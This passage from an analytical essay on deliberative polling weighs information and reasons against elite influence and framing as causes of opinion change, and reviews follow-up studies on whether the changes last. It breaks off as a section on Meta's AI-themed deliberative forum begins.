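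Counting the reasons participants can list is a crude test. Coders accepted bigotry as a reason someone might oppose balanced schools, but learning that opponents are bigoted would hardly persuade anyone to join them. A parent might know four weak arguments against a proposal but support it because of one good argument in favor. Researchers also did not ask participants to list reasons before the event, so they could only estimate what participants had learned by comparing them with the control group.

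Goyal and colleagues looked at the quality of arguments instead, and found that different ideas of what makes an argument good are associated with different outcomes. They suggest that participants take up well-reasoned arguments selectively, as deliberative theory would predict. This too is an association, and people who argue well may also be confident and likeable, so listeners may be responding to that.

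### How much to credit to information and reasons

Some of the change almost certainly comes from information and reasons. Participants learn facts, and they can state more of the case on each side than people who stayed at home. But nobody has established how much of the net change this learning causes, and the most direct tests, in Europolis and Omagh, found almost no connection between learning and opinion change. Both tests relied on poor measures of learning, so they are weak evidence that reasons don't matter. But advocates of deliberative polling still lack good evidence that reasons account for most of the change.

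Lindell cites studies suggesting that people who know less change their opinions more, but this doesn't settle why they change. Organizers would expect it because those people have the most to learn, and it also fits Zaller's account, in which people who know little about politics tend to accept whatever ideas they encounter.

When opinion changes only slightly, the cause makes little difference. If half of the 0.38-point effect on support for immigration in Europolis came from the atmosphere, the estimate of informed opinion would be too high by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The cause matters far more for a change like the one in Dallas, where Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US fell from 79 to 40 percent. If reasons accounted for only half of that fall, about 60 percent of informed Republicans would still support the policy.

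## How far organizers, experts and politicians steer the result

Opinions in deliberative polls may also change because participants absorb the positions and framing of the people who design and address the event. Researchers could test this elite-influence hypothesis by asking whether organizers and speakers with other views, equally careful about the facts, would have moved final opinions closer to their own. Some elite influence almost certainly exists, since it would be surprising if speakers affected participants only through their arguments. The claim that the polls show what an informed public would think is in doubt only if this influence accounts for much of the net change or could reverse it.

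Believing an expert is often reasonable. Suppose a hydrologist tells participants that a new reservoir would flood 40 farms and cut the risk of water shortages from one year in ten to one in fifty. A participant has good reason to accept these figures, because the hydrologist knows the subject and an opposing expert on the panel would probably object if she were wrong. The hydrologist then adds that the reservoir is worth the loss of 40 farms. Another participant agrees because her command of the figures impresses him. He has adopted her values, although training in hydrology gives nobody special insight into how much a farming community matters. Fishkin and Luskin's own definition of deliberation excludes this, because it requires people to consider arguments on their merits and not according to who makes them. But both participants tick the same box on the closing questionnaire, so organizers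 cannot tell from the answers who relied on the hydrologist's knowledge and who adopted her values.

### Zaller's model

Zaller set out the best-known account of elite influence in a 1992 book. He argued that most people have no fixed opinion on most issues. They have a collection of considerations, which are reasons to be for or against something, and they put together an answer when an interviewer asks for one:

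1. **Receiving.** People encounter and understand messages from politicians, experts and journalists. Those who pay more attention to politics receive more of them.
2. **Accepting or resisting.** People reject messages that they can see conflict with their values. They often need a cue to see the conflict, such as the speaker's party, and attentive people pick up more of these cues. Inattentive people accept most of what reaches them, even when the messages contradict one another.
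3. **Sampling.** When someone asks for their opinion, people average the considerations that come to mind, and recent ones come to mind most easily.

A simplified version of the model gives an idea of what to expect from a deliberative poll. Suppose a participant starts with *n₊* considerations in favor of a proposal and *n₋* against. The event supplies *m₊* messages in favor and *m₋* against. She receives a share *r* of all the messages, and accepts a share *a₊* of the favorable ones she receives and *a₋* of the unfavorable ones. If every consideration is equally likely to come to mind, her chance of answering yes is

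P(yes) = (n₊ + r·a₊·m₊) / (n₊ + r·a₊·m₊ + n₋ + r·a₋·m₋)

The participant starts with two considerations on each side of the reservoir question, so her chance of saying yes is 50 percent. Organizers who favor the reservoir supply 12 messages for it and 8 against, and she accepts half of those she notices. At home, where she might notice one message in ten, her chance would rise to only 52 percent. At the event, where she notices eight in ten, it rises to 57 percent, because the same bias in the messages has more effect when she pays more attention.

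Giving each side the same number of arguments would not solve this. With 10 arguments on each side, she still ends at 57 percent if she accepts 60 percent of those from the likeable speaker in favor and 40 percent of those from his dull opponent.

Even perfectly balanced messages would change some opinions. Someone with four considerations in favor and one against starts at 80 percent in favor, and accepting four new ones on each side lowers that to 62 percent. This resembles the moderation of extreme opinions in Dallas, but it happens without her weighing any of the considerations. The model also implies that part of the change should fade after the weekend, because recent considerations come to mind most easily.

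Other results from Dallas fit the model less well, because the parties moved closer together on most of the divisive proposals. Under the model, participants who can tell which party an argument comes from should accept their own side's arguments and reject the rest, which would keep the parties apart or push them further apart. So participants were not simply following partisan cues, though they could still have followed the overall message of the briefing and panels.

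Fishkin and Luskin attribute the changes in deliberative polls to information, because the participants who know most at the end account for a disproportionate share of the net change. Elite influence could produce the same pattern, since people who took in the most facts probably also took in more of everything else the speakers said. Fishkin and Luskin also report that participants' policy opinions become easier to predict from their values and factual beliefs. This is better evidence of reasoning, because people who merely copied a speaker would probably give answers less connected to their own values. But speakers can also teach people which policy is supposed to go with their values, and the cues in Zaller's model work partly this way.

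Zaller later came to think that elites have less influence than he had claimed. In a 1998 article about the Monica Lewinsky scandal, he argued that even a poorly informed public can recognize and focus on what matters to it.

### Where organizers have control

Organizers or their sponsors choose the subject and the proposals. The advisory board can object to a biased agenda, but its members represent sides in the existing debate. Suppose both main parties support farm subsidies and disagree only about their size. A board drawn equally from the two parties would check the arguments for larger and smaller subsidies, but might never notice that abolition was missing from the proposals.

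Organizers also choose the wording of the questions and the answer options. Revel and Pénigaud mention critics in sociology who regard public opinion as partly an artifact of such choices. Organizers ask the same questions before and after the event, so if a loaded question adds 10 points to support both times, the measured change is still correct. But the final level of support, which organizers attribute to an informed public, is 10 points too high.

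The briefing is easier for outsiders to check because organizers publish it. Somebody has to decide which factual claims it presents as debatable premises of an argument and which it presents as settled. "The reservoir will cost $2 billion" reads differently from "the water company expects the reservoir to cost $2 billion", and a board could easily approve either. Board members can also count the arguments on each side more easily than they can judge whether the briefing includes each side's best ones.

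Organizers balance the panels by inviting experts who disagree, but they cannot make those experts equally good speakers. Balance is also hard to define when nine in ten specialists agree. One speaker from each side makes the minority view look more common among specialists than it is, while a panel of nine against one makes the question look already decided.

Participants write the questions for the expert panel, which gives them some control. But in a citizens' panel about Covid restrictions in Finland, the questions depended on which experts were there. Participants asked experts in law and social science about emergency powers and the harm that restrictions do, and asked health experts about vaccines and new variants. Whoever picks the experts therefore has some influence over what participants ask.

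Moderators are easier to study because each leads only some of the groups, so researchers can compare groups with different moderators. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, including Fishkin, found no evidence that moderators influenced opinions in a deliberative poll in Tanzania. But in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2011) found that discussion leaders, whom organizers had assigned at random, had a large effect on the outcomes of public meetings in São Tomé and Príncipe. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because leaders of ordinary public meetings may have more room to steer than moderators trained to hide their opinions.

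A person with an agenda can also influence a group without officially leading it. In Myanmar, researchers randomly assigned union leaders to workers' discussions about an upcoming minimum wage negotiation, and the leaders built consensus around the policy their union preferred. Random sampling makes it unlikely that many such people will join a deliberative poll, and a good moderator can restrain those who do. But even an excellent moderator is unlikely to add an argument that the briefing left out.

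A sponsor may influence all these choices, and also decides whether to hold a poll at all. Advisory boards and published materials limit interference in polls that go ahead, but they can't stop a sponsor from declining to fund a poll because it fears the result. The Texas electricity companies had to consult their customers, whereas companies that volunteer to sponsor a poll, as some have done on AI, have more freedom to choose its subject and timing. Revel and Pénigaud want designers of methods for representing public opinion to state their choices openly, so that others can judge whether those choices are legitimate. This would help outsiders find problems, but not measure how much those problems had changed the result.

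### Conversation can cancel a frame

Framing an issue means presenting it so that some considerations seem more important than others. One politician might present the reservoir as a matter of water security and another as a matter of protecting the countryside, without either getting a fact wrong. Druckman and Nelson (2003), in *Framing and Deliberation*, found that conversations that included conflicting perspectives eliminated the effect of such frames, but conversations that included only common perspectives left it intact.

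This is encouraging for deliberative polls, whose groups usually contain a mix of opinions. But everyone in a deliberative poll has read the same briefing. If it presents the reservoir mainly as a matter of water security, nobody has read one that presents it mainly as a threat to the countryside, and participants can correct the emphasis only with perspectives they already had. They will have plenty of these on immigration, but probably far fewer on how an electricity company should plan its supply. When the issue is unfamiliar and the briefing is slanted, the closer comparison is with the conversations that had only common perspectives, which did nothing to reduce framing effects.

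### A politician without an opponent

Minozzi, Neblo and colleagues tested what happens when constituents meet a politician directly (*Field experiment evidence of substantive, attributional, and behavioral persuasion*, 2015). In 2006, seven Democrats and five Republicans from the House of Representatives held 19 online meetings about immigration, each with around 20 constituents. In 2008, Senator Carl Levin of Michigan discussed the treatment of suspected terrorists with 175 constituents. People typed questions, a screener posted them in roughly the order they arrived, and the politician answered aloud. In the 2006 meetings this took 35 minutes, and the constituents then chatted among themselves.

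The researchers randomly assigned willing participants either to read background material and meet their politician, or only to read the material. It came from nonpartisan sources, but the politicians' staff vetted it. Because both groups received it, a difference between them a week after the meeting could not be due to the reading alone.

Many people assigned to a meeting didn't attend, so comparing everyone in the two groups would understate the effect of attending. The researchers corrected for this by attributing the whole difference to those who attended. In Levin's case, 175 of the 462 people assigned to the meeting attended, or 38 percent. If assignment raised average agreement with him by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1, the effect on those who attended would be about 0.035 / 0.38 = 0.092. The table gives their estimates.

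| Effect of attending, on scales from 0 to 1 | House members | Senator Levin |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on a topic discussed at length (a path to citizenship; waterboarding) | 0.144 | 0.092 |
| Agreement on a topic hardly discussed or not at all (levels of legal immigration; closing Guantánamo) | 0.033 | −0.054 |
| Trust in the politician | 0.118 | 0.105 |
| Approval of the politician | 0.076 | 0.107 |
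| Intention to vote for the politician | 0.138 | 0.105 |

On citizenship, people moved toward their representative by about a seventh of the scale, slightly more than average opinion on sending offenders to prison changed over the whole Manchester weekend. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 0.03 to 0.26 of the scale, and it is the only result that could disappear under pessimistic assumptions about people who skipped the later survey. The estimate for waterboarding was also on the border of statistical significance.

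These figures measure how far constituents moved toward their own politician's position. If politicians who supported a path to citizenship and those who opposed it were equally persuasive, their two groups of constituents would have ended up about 0.29 further apart than if they had only read the material.

Constituents showed no significant movement on topics that the meetings left out, so they did not adopt the politician's entire outlook. They were also not merely learning what their own party thought, because people from other parties moved about as much as those from the politician's party. The politicians may have given them good reasons, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of reasons from that of authority and emotional appeal, and Minozzi and colleagues leave that to later research. The increases in trust and in voting intentions suggest that people were also responding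 to the politician personally, although someone who argues well may deserve more trust.

These results are compatible with Druckman and Nelson's. People heard conflicting perspectives in the conversations that canceled a frame's effect, whereas in the online meetings one politician did nearly all the talking and constituents could only type short questions and comments. In Zaller's model, a conversation with conflicting perspectives makes the number of messages on each side more equal, while a lone politician supplies far more on one side.

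A deliberative poll is designed to resemble the conversations with conflicting perspectives. Its panels include opposing speakers, whom the politicians in these meetings did not have to face. But a panel protects participants from one-sided persuasion only on the points where its members disagree. Suppose a panel on pensions consists of four economists who all favor a higher retirement age and argue only about how quickly to raise it. Participants would hear no panelist argue against raising it at all, which would put them in much the same position as Levin's constituents.

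### Experiments that vary the experts

Researchers have rarely set out to vary the briefing or the experts in a citizens' panel. The Finnish panel on Covid restrictions, held online over a weekend in March 2021, is an exception. Half of its 70 participants questioned a law professor and a sociologist on Saturday, then a medical superintendent and an epidemiologist on Sunday. The other half questioned them in the opposite order. The legal and social experts were more critical of strict, mandatory measures, while the health experts worried more about people ignoring the rules.

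Participants who met the health experts on Saturday were clearly more in favor of firm restrictions rather than recommendations afterward. This shift reversed after they met the legal and social experts on Sunday. Neither the experts' field nor the order in which they appeared had a significant effect on support for five restrictions, measured on an index from 0 to 50.

The Finnish researchers concluded that their results dispel some of the concerns that experts dominate such panels. The index result supports this only weakly, because opinions varied so much that two groups of 35 people could differ by around 5 points by chance, or somewhat less after adjusting for their starting opinions. The shift on Saturday is also a reason for caution, because participants might have gone home with the opinions they held that evening if the organizers had invited only health experts. The later reversal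 is a good argument for inviting experts from several fields, but it also means that the choice of fields could affect the outcome. By Sunday everyone had met all four experts, so the experiment does not show what would have happened if the organizers had left one pair out.

The deliberative poll in Tanzania offers less direct evidence. Soon after the country discovered large reserves of natural gas, a national sample discussed what to do with them and heard from well-known experts. Support rose for independent oversight of the revenue, limits on government borrowing, and selling the gas abroad rather than subsidizing fuel at home. Sandefur and colleagues describe measures of this kind as prudential and economically orthodox, so participants may have picked up the economists' outlook. If so, they seem to have been selective, because deliberation also reinforced their strong preference for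 spending the revenue quickly, which a cautious economist would be unlikely to recommend.

Sandefur and colleagues attribute the effects to deliberation itself rather than to information alone. But the deliberation included the experts, so this does not separate the experts' influence from that of the discussion. The absence of effects from facilitators and fellow participants does not separate them either, because an expert could have moved every group in the same way.

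Researchers could easily learn more by giving the panelists the same questionnaire and checking whether participants moved toward the panelists' answers, but they seem hardly ever to have done this. Sanders had only participants' ratings of how helpful the experts and politicians had been, and those ratings predicted very little. On many questions, movement toward the experts would be hard to interpret, because participants who learn what hydrologists know might agree with them for good reasons. The most informative questions would be about values, such as how much a farming community matters compared with a reliable water supply. If the panelists all leaned the same way on such a question and participants followed them, the panelists' expertise would be a poor justification for the shift.

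### Changing the speaker and keeping the argument

A better experiment would keep the arguments the same and change who makes them. Organizers could agree on the evidence and arguments for both sides, then hold several parallel events about the reservoir, each with its own panel. In half the events, a distinguished and engaging speaker would present the case in favor and a duller one the case against. In the other half, they would swap. The speakers would have to be willing to argue either side, as lawyers are. Organizers could also compare two briefings in the same experiment, one from supporters of the reservoir and one from opponents.

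If 66 percent of participants ended up in favor of the reservoir when the engaging speaker supported it, and 54 percent when he opposed it, the 12-point gap would be elite influence, because participants in both versions had heard the same arguments. If 60 percent ended up in favor in both versions, it would be hard to argue that personal influence had produced the result.

To detect a gap of 10 points reliably, researchers would need about 400 participants in each version, even if everyone answered independently. People who spend a weekend in the same group and hear the same panel do not answer independently, so the real number would be higher. Each version would also need several panels, so that one panel's unusually good performance could not decide the result. Such an experiment would be much larger than the usual deliberative poll. Still, organizers could use the method even with too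 few participants to measure the effect precisely. In the example, averaging the two versions gives 60 percent, which no longer depends on which side had the better speaker.

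## Follow-up surveys on whether the changes last

Follow-up surveys show whether participants keep their new opinions after they go home. If they changed their minds only because of a charming speaker or a friendly group, many would probably change back. Persistence is only indirect evidence that an opinion was well considered, though, because people can forget good reasons and can keep a mistaken opinion for years.

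### Retention and the control group

Let P₁ be participants' support for a proposal before the event, P₂ their support at the end and P₃ their support at the follow-up. Then

Retention = (P₃ − P₁) / (P₂ − P₁)

Take the earlier example, with support at 50, 62 and then 59 percent and retention of 75 percent. If the proposal was for a reservoir and a drought meanwhile raised support in the control group from 50 to 56 percent, the event probably accounts for only 3 of the 9 remaining points. Subtracting the control group's changes, with C for its support at the same three times, gives

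Adjusted retention = [(P₃ − P₁) − (C₃ − C₁)] / [(P₂ − P₁) − (C₂ − C₁)]

If the control group did not change over the weekend itself, this is 3/12, or 25 percent. The correction can also raise retention. If a construction scandal had cut support in the control group to 44 percent and brought participants back to 50, unadjusted retention would be zero. Adjusted retention would be 50 percent, because participants would still be 6 points above where they would have been without the weekend.

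Estimates of retention also depend on which questions researchers include. The largest immediate shifts are partly due to chance and tend to shrink when researchers ask again, so an estimate based only on those questions will be too low. An estimate based only on questions that still show a significant change at the follow-up will be too high.

### Democratic Reform after three months

In a later edition of America in One Room, more than 500 Americans deliberated online about voting and elections. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* follow-up on democratic reform surveyed them and a control group again about three months later. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of participants who held each view.

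| View | Before | At the end | Three months later | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore voting rights to people with felony convictions on their release | 50 | 65 | 58 | 53% |
| Do not let party representatives challenge voters' eligibility at the polls or during the count | 49 | 72 | 59 | 43% |
| Audit a random sample of ballots in each election | 57 | 64 | 64 | 100% |
| Make each state's chief electoral officer nonpartisan | 49 | 54 | 54 | 100% |
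| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44 | 53 | 49 | 56% |
| Keep the current single-member districts | 46 | 40 | 39 | 117% |
| My political opinions are worth listening to | 65 | 75 | 74 | 90% |

The lab reports that overall support for online voter registration rose from 45 to 56 percent by the end of the weekend, but it gives a later figure only for Republicans. Their support rose from 30 to 48 percent and then fell to 38 percent, so 44 percent of the increase remained.

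The retention figures are not adjusted for changes in the control group, because the lab's summary gives no percentages for that group. The lab does say that every policy change it reports, from the first survey to the last, differed significantly from the control group's. This is good evidence that the weekend had some lasting effects. But because the lab reported only proposals on which a change had lasted, the table probably overstates retention across the whole questionnaire.

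The figures for individual proposals are also imprecise. If 30 percent of 500 participants give a different answer the second time, the margin of error on the change is about 5 points either way. The measured 7-point rise in support for audits could really have been 3 points or 11, and so could the 7 points that remained at follow-up. A good deal of the rise could therefore have faded even though measured retention was 100 percent.

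### Kaposvár after a year

The deliberative poll in Kaposvár, Hungary, produced much less lasting change. Lengyel, Göncz and Vépy-Schlemmer (2015), in *Temporary and Lasting Effects of a Deliberative Event*, followed up 90 of its 108 participants in August 2009, about 14 months after the event. They compared these participants with 96 people who had answered the first survey and expressed interest in the event but did not attend.

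This control group was in some ways a good choice, since people who had been willing to come probably resembled the participants more than people who had refused did. But they may have differed from the participants in ways that kept them at home. For example, 38 percent were employees, compared with 24 percent of the participants. Organizers had also sent the briefing to everyone who said they were ready to attend, so many in the control group had probably received it. If some read it and changed their minds, the comparison would understate the effect of the whole deliberative poll.

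Lengyel and colleagues examined 20 questions about unemployment, the economy and the EU. Average opinion changed significantly on about half of them immediately after the event, and on about a quarter between the first survey and the last. The share of participants who thought the government had a duty to provide jobs for everyone fell from 38 to 17 percent over the event, but was 43 percent a year later. Support for paying benefits to everyone in need rose from 53 to 80 percent, then fell to 59. On both questions, the control group's answers a year later were very similar to its original ones.

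Some of the lasting changes probably had nothing to do with deliberation. Support for more government spending, even if it meant higher taxes, rose from 28 to 34 percent over the event and then to 42 percent by the follow-up, an unadjusted retention of over 200 percent. But support also rose significantly in the control group during a year of severe economic crisis in Hungary.

After comparing the two groups, Lengyel and colleagues credited the event with only two lasting effects:

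- Participants wanted the EU to distribute a larger share of tax revenue. The average share they favored rose from 10 to 23 percent and was 19 percent a year later, while the control group's went only from 15 to 16.
- Participants remained about as favorable to an open market as they had been before the event, while the control group turned against it. Their initial enthusiasm after the event had faded, so retention was close to zero, but deliberation may have protected them from the general loss of confidence in markets.

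Even these two results are uncertain. Lengyel and colleagues counted differences as significant at the 10 percent level. At that level, about two of 20 questions would show a change by chance. The participants' change on EU taxes would easily be significant at a stricter level, but they had started well below the control group, and some of their rise may have been a return to more typical answers.

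However, the study was too small to rule out moderate lasting effects. If individuals' answers changed over the year with a standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, a lasting effect would have to be about 0.12 for researchers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it with 90 participants and 96 controls. That is as large as the immediate fall in support for prison sentences in Manchester. A study of this size would usually miss an effect half as large.

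Lengyel and colleagues also added up the size of each person's changes on all 20 questions, whatever their direction. Over the year, participants did not change significantly more than the control group. The researchers call this their most important negative finding and conclude that deliberative polling does not change people's views permanently. One small study cannot support so strong a conclusion, but the results show that large shifts on the last afternoon can disappear within a year. The researchers suggest holding such events shortly before important decisions, while people are still informed and motivated.

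### Denmark, Idaho and Edmonton

Denmark's poll on the euro had a much higher follow-up rate. *Deliberativt demokrati og den nationale folkehøring om euroen* (Andersen and Hansen 2002) reports that researchers interviewed 355 of the 364 participants again about three months after the event, after the country had voted in the referendum.

Researchers asked participants in a Danish deliberative poll whether joining the euro would damage the country's welfare state. On a scale from 0 to 100, average agreement rose from 35 at recruitment to 43 at the end of the event, then fell to 39 three months later, so half of the change remained. Participants also became less certain, but this mostly wore off. The share who completely agreed or completely disagreed fell from 64 to 43 percent, then rose to 57 percent. The share who said they didn't know fell from 14 to 7 percent and then rose only to 9 percent.

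Individual answers were unstable throughout. On the welfare question, 14 percent of participants switched sides between recruitment and arrival, 10 percent during the weekend and 13 percent in the three months afterward. If the event had settled people's opinions, fewer might have switched afterward, although the referendum campaign gave them plenty of reason to reconsider. Researchers interviewed a separate sample of 1,005 Danes only once, at the time of the event, so those interviews cannot show how many people would have switched sides without deliberating.

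*Evaluating the Short- and Long-term Effects of a Modified Deliberative Poll* (Hall, Wilson and Newman, 2011) covers a one-day discussion of energy in Idaho. Sixty-one participants answered a survey immediately afterward, and 44 answered one eight months later. The group's average opinions changed little, apart from a fall in support for nuclear power. Up to about 30 percent of individuals had substantially changed their preferences immediately afterward, and again months later. But many of those who changed their preferences between the two later surveys presumably did so for reasons in their own lives, and Hall and colleagues conclude that the event did not produce very durable opinions.

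A citizens' panel on climate policy in Edmonton, Canada, had more lasting effects. It was more demanding than a deliberative poll, since its members met for 42 hours over six Saturdays and wrote joint recommendations for the city council. Boulianne, Loptson and Kahane (2018), in *Citizen Panels and Opinion Polls*, found that opinions shifted on two of five policies and had not reverted six months later. On a four-point scale, average support for energy-efficient travel fell from 3.57 to 3.29 and was 3.22 six months later. Support for renewable energy fell from 3.69 to 3.40 and was then 3.37.

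Fewer than 50 members answered each question, and both immediate changes were close to the usual threshold for significance. Boulianne and colleagues also surveyed the wider public only once, at the time of the follow-up, when public support for the two policies was 3.27 and 3.26. Public support might have been higher the previous autumn, and if so, the panel would explain little of its members' lasting doubts about climate policy. The members' extra time together and their work on a joint text may have helped their opinions to last, but it is impossible to tell from only one panel.

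### Opinions and votes after Dallas

The 2019 America in One Room poll had a larger sample and its own control group. To track policy opinions, Fishkin and colleagues averaged each person's answers to the 26 most divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). They surveyed participants again in July 2020, ten months after the weekend in Dallas.

| Issue | Before | At the end | Ten months later | Retention |
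|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | 28% |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | 16% |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | 15% |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 92% |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | Below zero |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 | 33% |

The three largest shifts mostly disappeared. Retention was high on health care, but the original shift was only a quarter of a point. Fishkin and colleagues report that the long-term effects on policy opinions appear to vanish when they compare participants with the control group. *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, a summary by the Stanford research center CDDRL, describes the remaining difference from the control group as small but significant. Little of the original change was left on either account, but the article by Fishkin and colleagues should take precedence because it reports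 the analysis itself.

Fishkin and colleagues found that in October 2020, participants intended to vote for Joe Biden over Donald Trump by a margin of 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group, which was close to the national result. Participants also followed the campaign more closely and were more likely to think their opinions were worth listening to. At the end of the weekend, they knew no more than before about which party controlled each house of Congress, but they knew more ten months later, so they had apparently begun learning about politics on their own.

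Fishkin and colleagues call this combination a civic awakening, and use mediation analysis to test whether it explains the votes. If attending changes an intermediate factor by *a*, and each unit of that factor changes the probability of a vote by *b*, the effect through that factor is *a* × *b*. For example, if attending raises the share of people who follow the campaign by 10 percentage points, and following it raises a person's chance of voting by 20 points, this path raises turnout by 2 points.

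Political knowledge, confidence in one's own opinions, and following the campaign each helped to explain whether people intended to vote. Of the factors tested, only the leftward shift in policy opinions over the weekend significantly helped to explain intentions to vote for Biden. It raised the probability of voting for him by about 2 percentage points on average, and by about 6 among people whose initial scores were between 3 and 5. Results based on the votes people later reported were broadly similar, and did not change much when the analysis included only people who had voted according to public records.

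An effect of 2 points is small compared with the difference in voting. Moving 12 of every 100 voters from Trump to Biden would widen the gap between the candidates by 24 points, so the weekend's policy shift explains perhaps a sixth of the difference. The estimate also depends on nothing unmeasured affecting both the intermediate factor and the vote. A person who was already losing patience with Trump in 2019 might have moved left that weekend and voted for Biden later, even if the weekend had no effect on the vote.

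Fishkin and colleagues checked several other explanations. The kinds of people who dropped out did not differ much between the two groups, and participants had not started out noticeably more tolerant of people who disagreed with them. Participants also did not judge the federal response to the pandemic more harshly than control group members with similar initial policy opinions. This last result makes it less likely that the pandemic caused the gap, but it is also a little surprising if deliberation turned so many people against the president.

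A large difference in votes remained after most of the difference in policy opinions had disappeared, and nobody has fully explained why. The Idaho event gives some reason for caution about a civic awakening, because Hall and colleagues found little evidence that its participants became more politically active or discussed what they had learned with others. But a weekend in Dallas is a much bigger experience than a day in Idaho, and a presidential campaign gives people more to follow.

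### Other signs of a considered opinion

Someone can hold the same opinion for years because she never thinks about it. A considered opinion should also fit with her other opinions and actions, survive a good argument against it, and be one she would endorse if she knew how she came to hold it.

*Using a Deliberative Poll on breast cancer screening* (Jensen, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) examined whether participants' opinions in Denmark became more consistent and stable. Correlations between pairs of opinions that should go together all increased. Answers also became more stable, since the correlation between the first two surveys was weaker than the correlations between later ones. But answering the same questions several times can make people more consistent without any deliberation, so a control group that answers just as often is essential.

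Voting provides another test of consistency. *America in One Room: Climate and Energy* was a 2021 online deliberative poll with 962 participants and a control group of 661. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) reports on a survey a year later, just before the congressional elections. Participants who considered climate change more important were much more likely to want a Democratic Congress, but there was hardly any such relationship in the control group. Concern about crime or the state of democracy, which participants had not discussed, predicted party preference equally strongly in both groups. This suggests that participants connected their votes to the issue they had deliberated about, but it does not show that their policy opinions had lasted.

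The corresponding result from Dallas is harder to interpret. Policy opinions predicted votes better among participants than in the control group. But the participants' advantage was greatest when Fishkin and colleagues used opinions from July 2020, by which time most of the shift had disappeared, and smallest when they used opinions from the end of the weekend. One would expect the opposite if the opinions people held at the end of the weekend had guided them afterward. The three estimates may not differ by more than chance, but they are no evidence that people voted on their conclusions from the weekend.

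Deliberation can also lead more of a group to rank the options along a common scale, which makes circular majorities less likely, even if the change in the group's average does not last. Christian List and colleagues studied this in a 2013 article on deliberative polls. If participants rank keeping the retirement age, raising it by one year and raising it by five, someone who puts five years first, no change second and one year last does not fit the order from smallest to largest increase. Researchers can find the order that fits the largest share of participants and see whether that share grows. A briefing that presents every option in terms of its cost could also increase the share, so growth does not prove that people reflected.

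Researchers cannot test resistance to counterarguments very well by repeating the questionnaire, because they don't know which arguments people have heard since the event. They could instead give participants and the control group a strong new argument against their current opinion, then compare how far each group moves. A participant who changes her mind has not necessarily failed the test, because the new argument might be better than anything she heard at the event.

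Whether participants endorse their changes of opinion is hard to establish because, as researchers in Finland have found, they often do not notice them. A woman who opposed a policy in May and supports it in June may believe that she always supported it. The arguments could still have persuaded her, but she cannot have considered the change and approved of it. Asking people whether they valued the event is a poor substitute. A year later, the Kaposvár participants still rated their event positively on most points, but they gave it less credit for improving their knowledge and gave more weight to the payment as a reason for attending.

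### Why opinions return

When opinions drift back, the event's influence may have worn off, for example because participants had been going along with the people in the room. Or participants may have reached a better judgment and then lost it as they forgot the arguments and went back to one-sided news and like-minded friends. Fishkin and colleagues favor the second explanation. They add that reversion matters little when a government consults a random sample, because the government wants to know what people think while the issues are fresh.

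This defense is reasonable if participants later forget their reasons, just as a court does not reopen a verdict because a juror has forgotten the evidence. It would be more worrying if many participants said a month later that they had been swayed by a speaker's skill rather than the arguments. A survey that shows only that opinions reverted cannot distinguish these cases.

A year after the Kaposvár event, most of the participants' opinions had returned to where they began, although participants still knew more than before about legal rules and local industry. Forgetting those facts therefore cannot explain the reversal, but participants may have forgotten the arguments. In Omagh, participants had lost more than half of their lead over the control group within a month when asked to list reasons.

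In the Democratic Reform poll, Republicans' changes on a belief and a related policy opinion faded by similar proportions. The share of Republicans who thought that more opportunities to register would lead to more fraud fell from 57 to 41 percent, then rose to 49. They kept half of that change and 44 percent of their change on online registration. This fits the idea that the belief about fraud supported the policy opinion and that people gradually returned to their earlier views on both, although a general wish to please the organizers could have produced the same pattern as it wore off.

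If party pressure were the main reason opinions shifted back, people should reverse most of the changes that took them away from their party's position. Republican support for restoring felons' voting rights rose from 35 to 57 percent, then fell to 48 by the follow-up. Republicans therefore kept 59 percent of their change, slightly more than the sample as a whole. But their support for nonpartisan electoral officers rose only slightly and then fell almost to where it began, while Democrats kept their increase. These comparisons give the party-pressure explanation little support, but they involve too few proposals to rule it out.

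Friends and neighbors may affect whether changes last. In Edmonton, panel members began more enthusiastic about climate policies than the public, and deliberation moved them closer to the public's views on renewable energy and travel. Boulianne and colleagues suggest that the people around them then reinforced their doubts. In Dallas, by contrast, participants went home to people who had not deliberated and mostly still held their original opinions. If surroundings matter this much, retention depends partly on whether deliberation happened to move people toward or away from their neighbors' views, which has little to do with how well they reasoned. Europolis participants' support for immigration rose after they went home, so a return to ordinary life does not always undo a change.

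Organizers could test these explanations. Three months after an event like the Democratic Reform poll, they could send a random half of the participants a short reminder of the main arguments on both sides before asking the questions again. If support for restoring felons' voting rights were 65 percent among those who received the reminder and 58 percent among the rest, forgetting would be the likely cause of the decline. If it were 58 percent in both halves, participants had probably either stopped being influenced by the event or found reasons to reconsider. Organizers could then show participants all their earlier answers and ask which one they stand by and why. The replies would help organizers decide whether 50, 65 or 58 percent is the best estimate of considered support.

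## Deliberative polls about AI and comparisons with language models

Since 2023, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several deliberative polls about AI, most with companies that make or use it. Researchers have also used the results of earlier polls as a standard for judging how language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, influence the people who talk to them.

### Meta's forum on chatbots

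Meta calls its deliberative events Community Forums. The first full one, on bullying and harassment in virtual worlds, had over 6,000 participants in 32 countries, according to Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024). In October 2023, Meta worked with the Stanford lab and the Behavioral Insights Team, a research consultancy, to hold another on how chatbots should deal with their users.

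*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals by video. Software ran the small groups by managing the queue of speakers, nudging quiet people to talk and intervening when someone was uncivil. No human moderator could steer a group, but the same software shaped the discussion in all of them.

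The table shows average ratings on a scale from 0 to 10, before and after the weekend. The figures in parentheses are the changes minus the control group's change, and an asterisk marks statistically significant results.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
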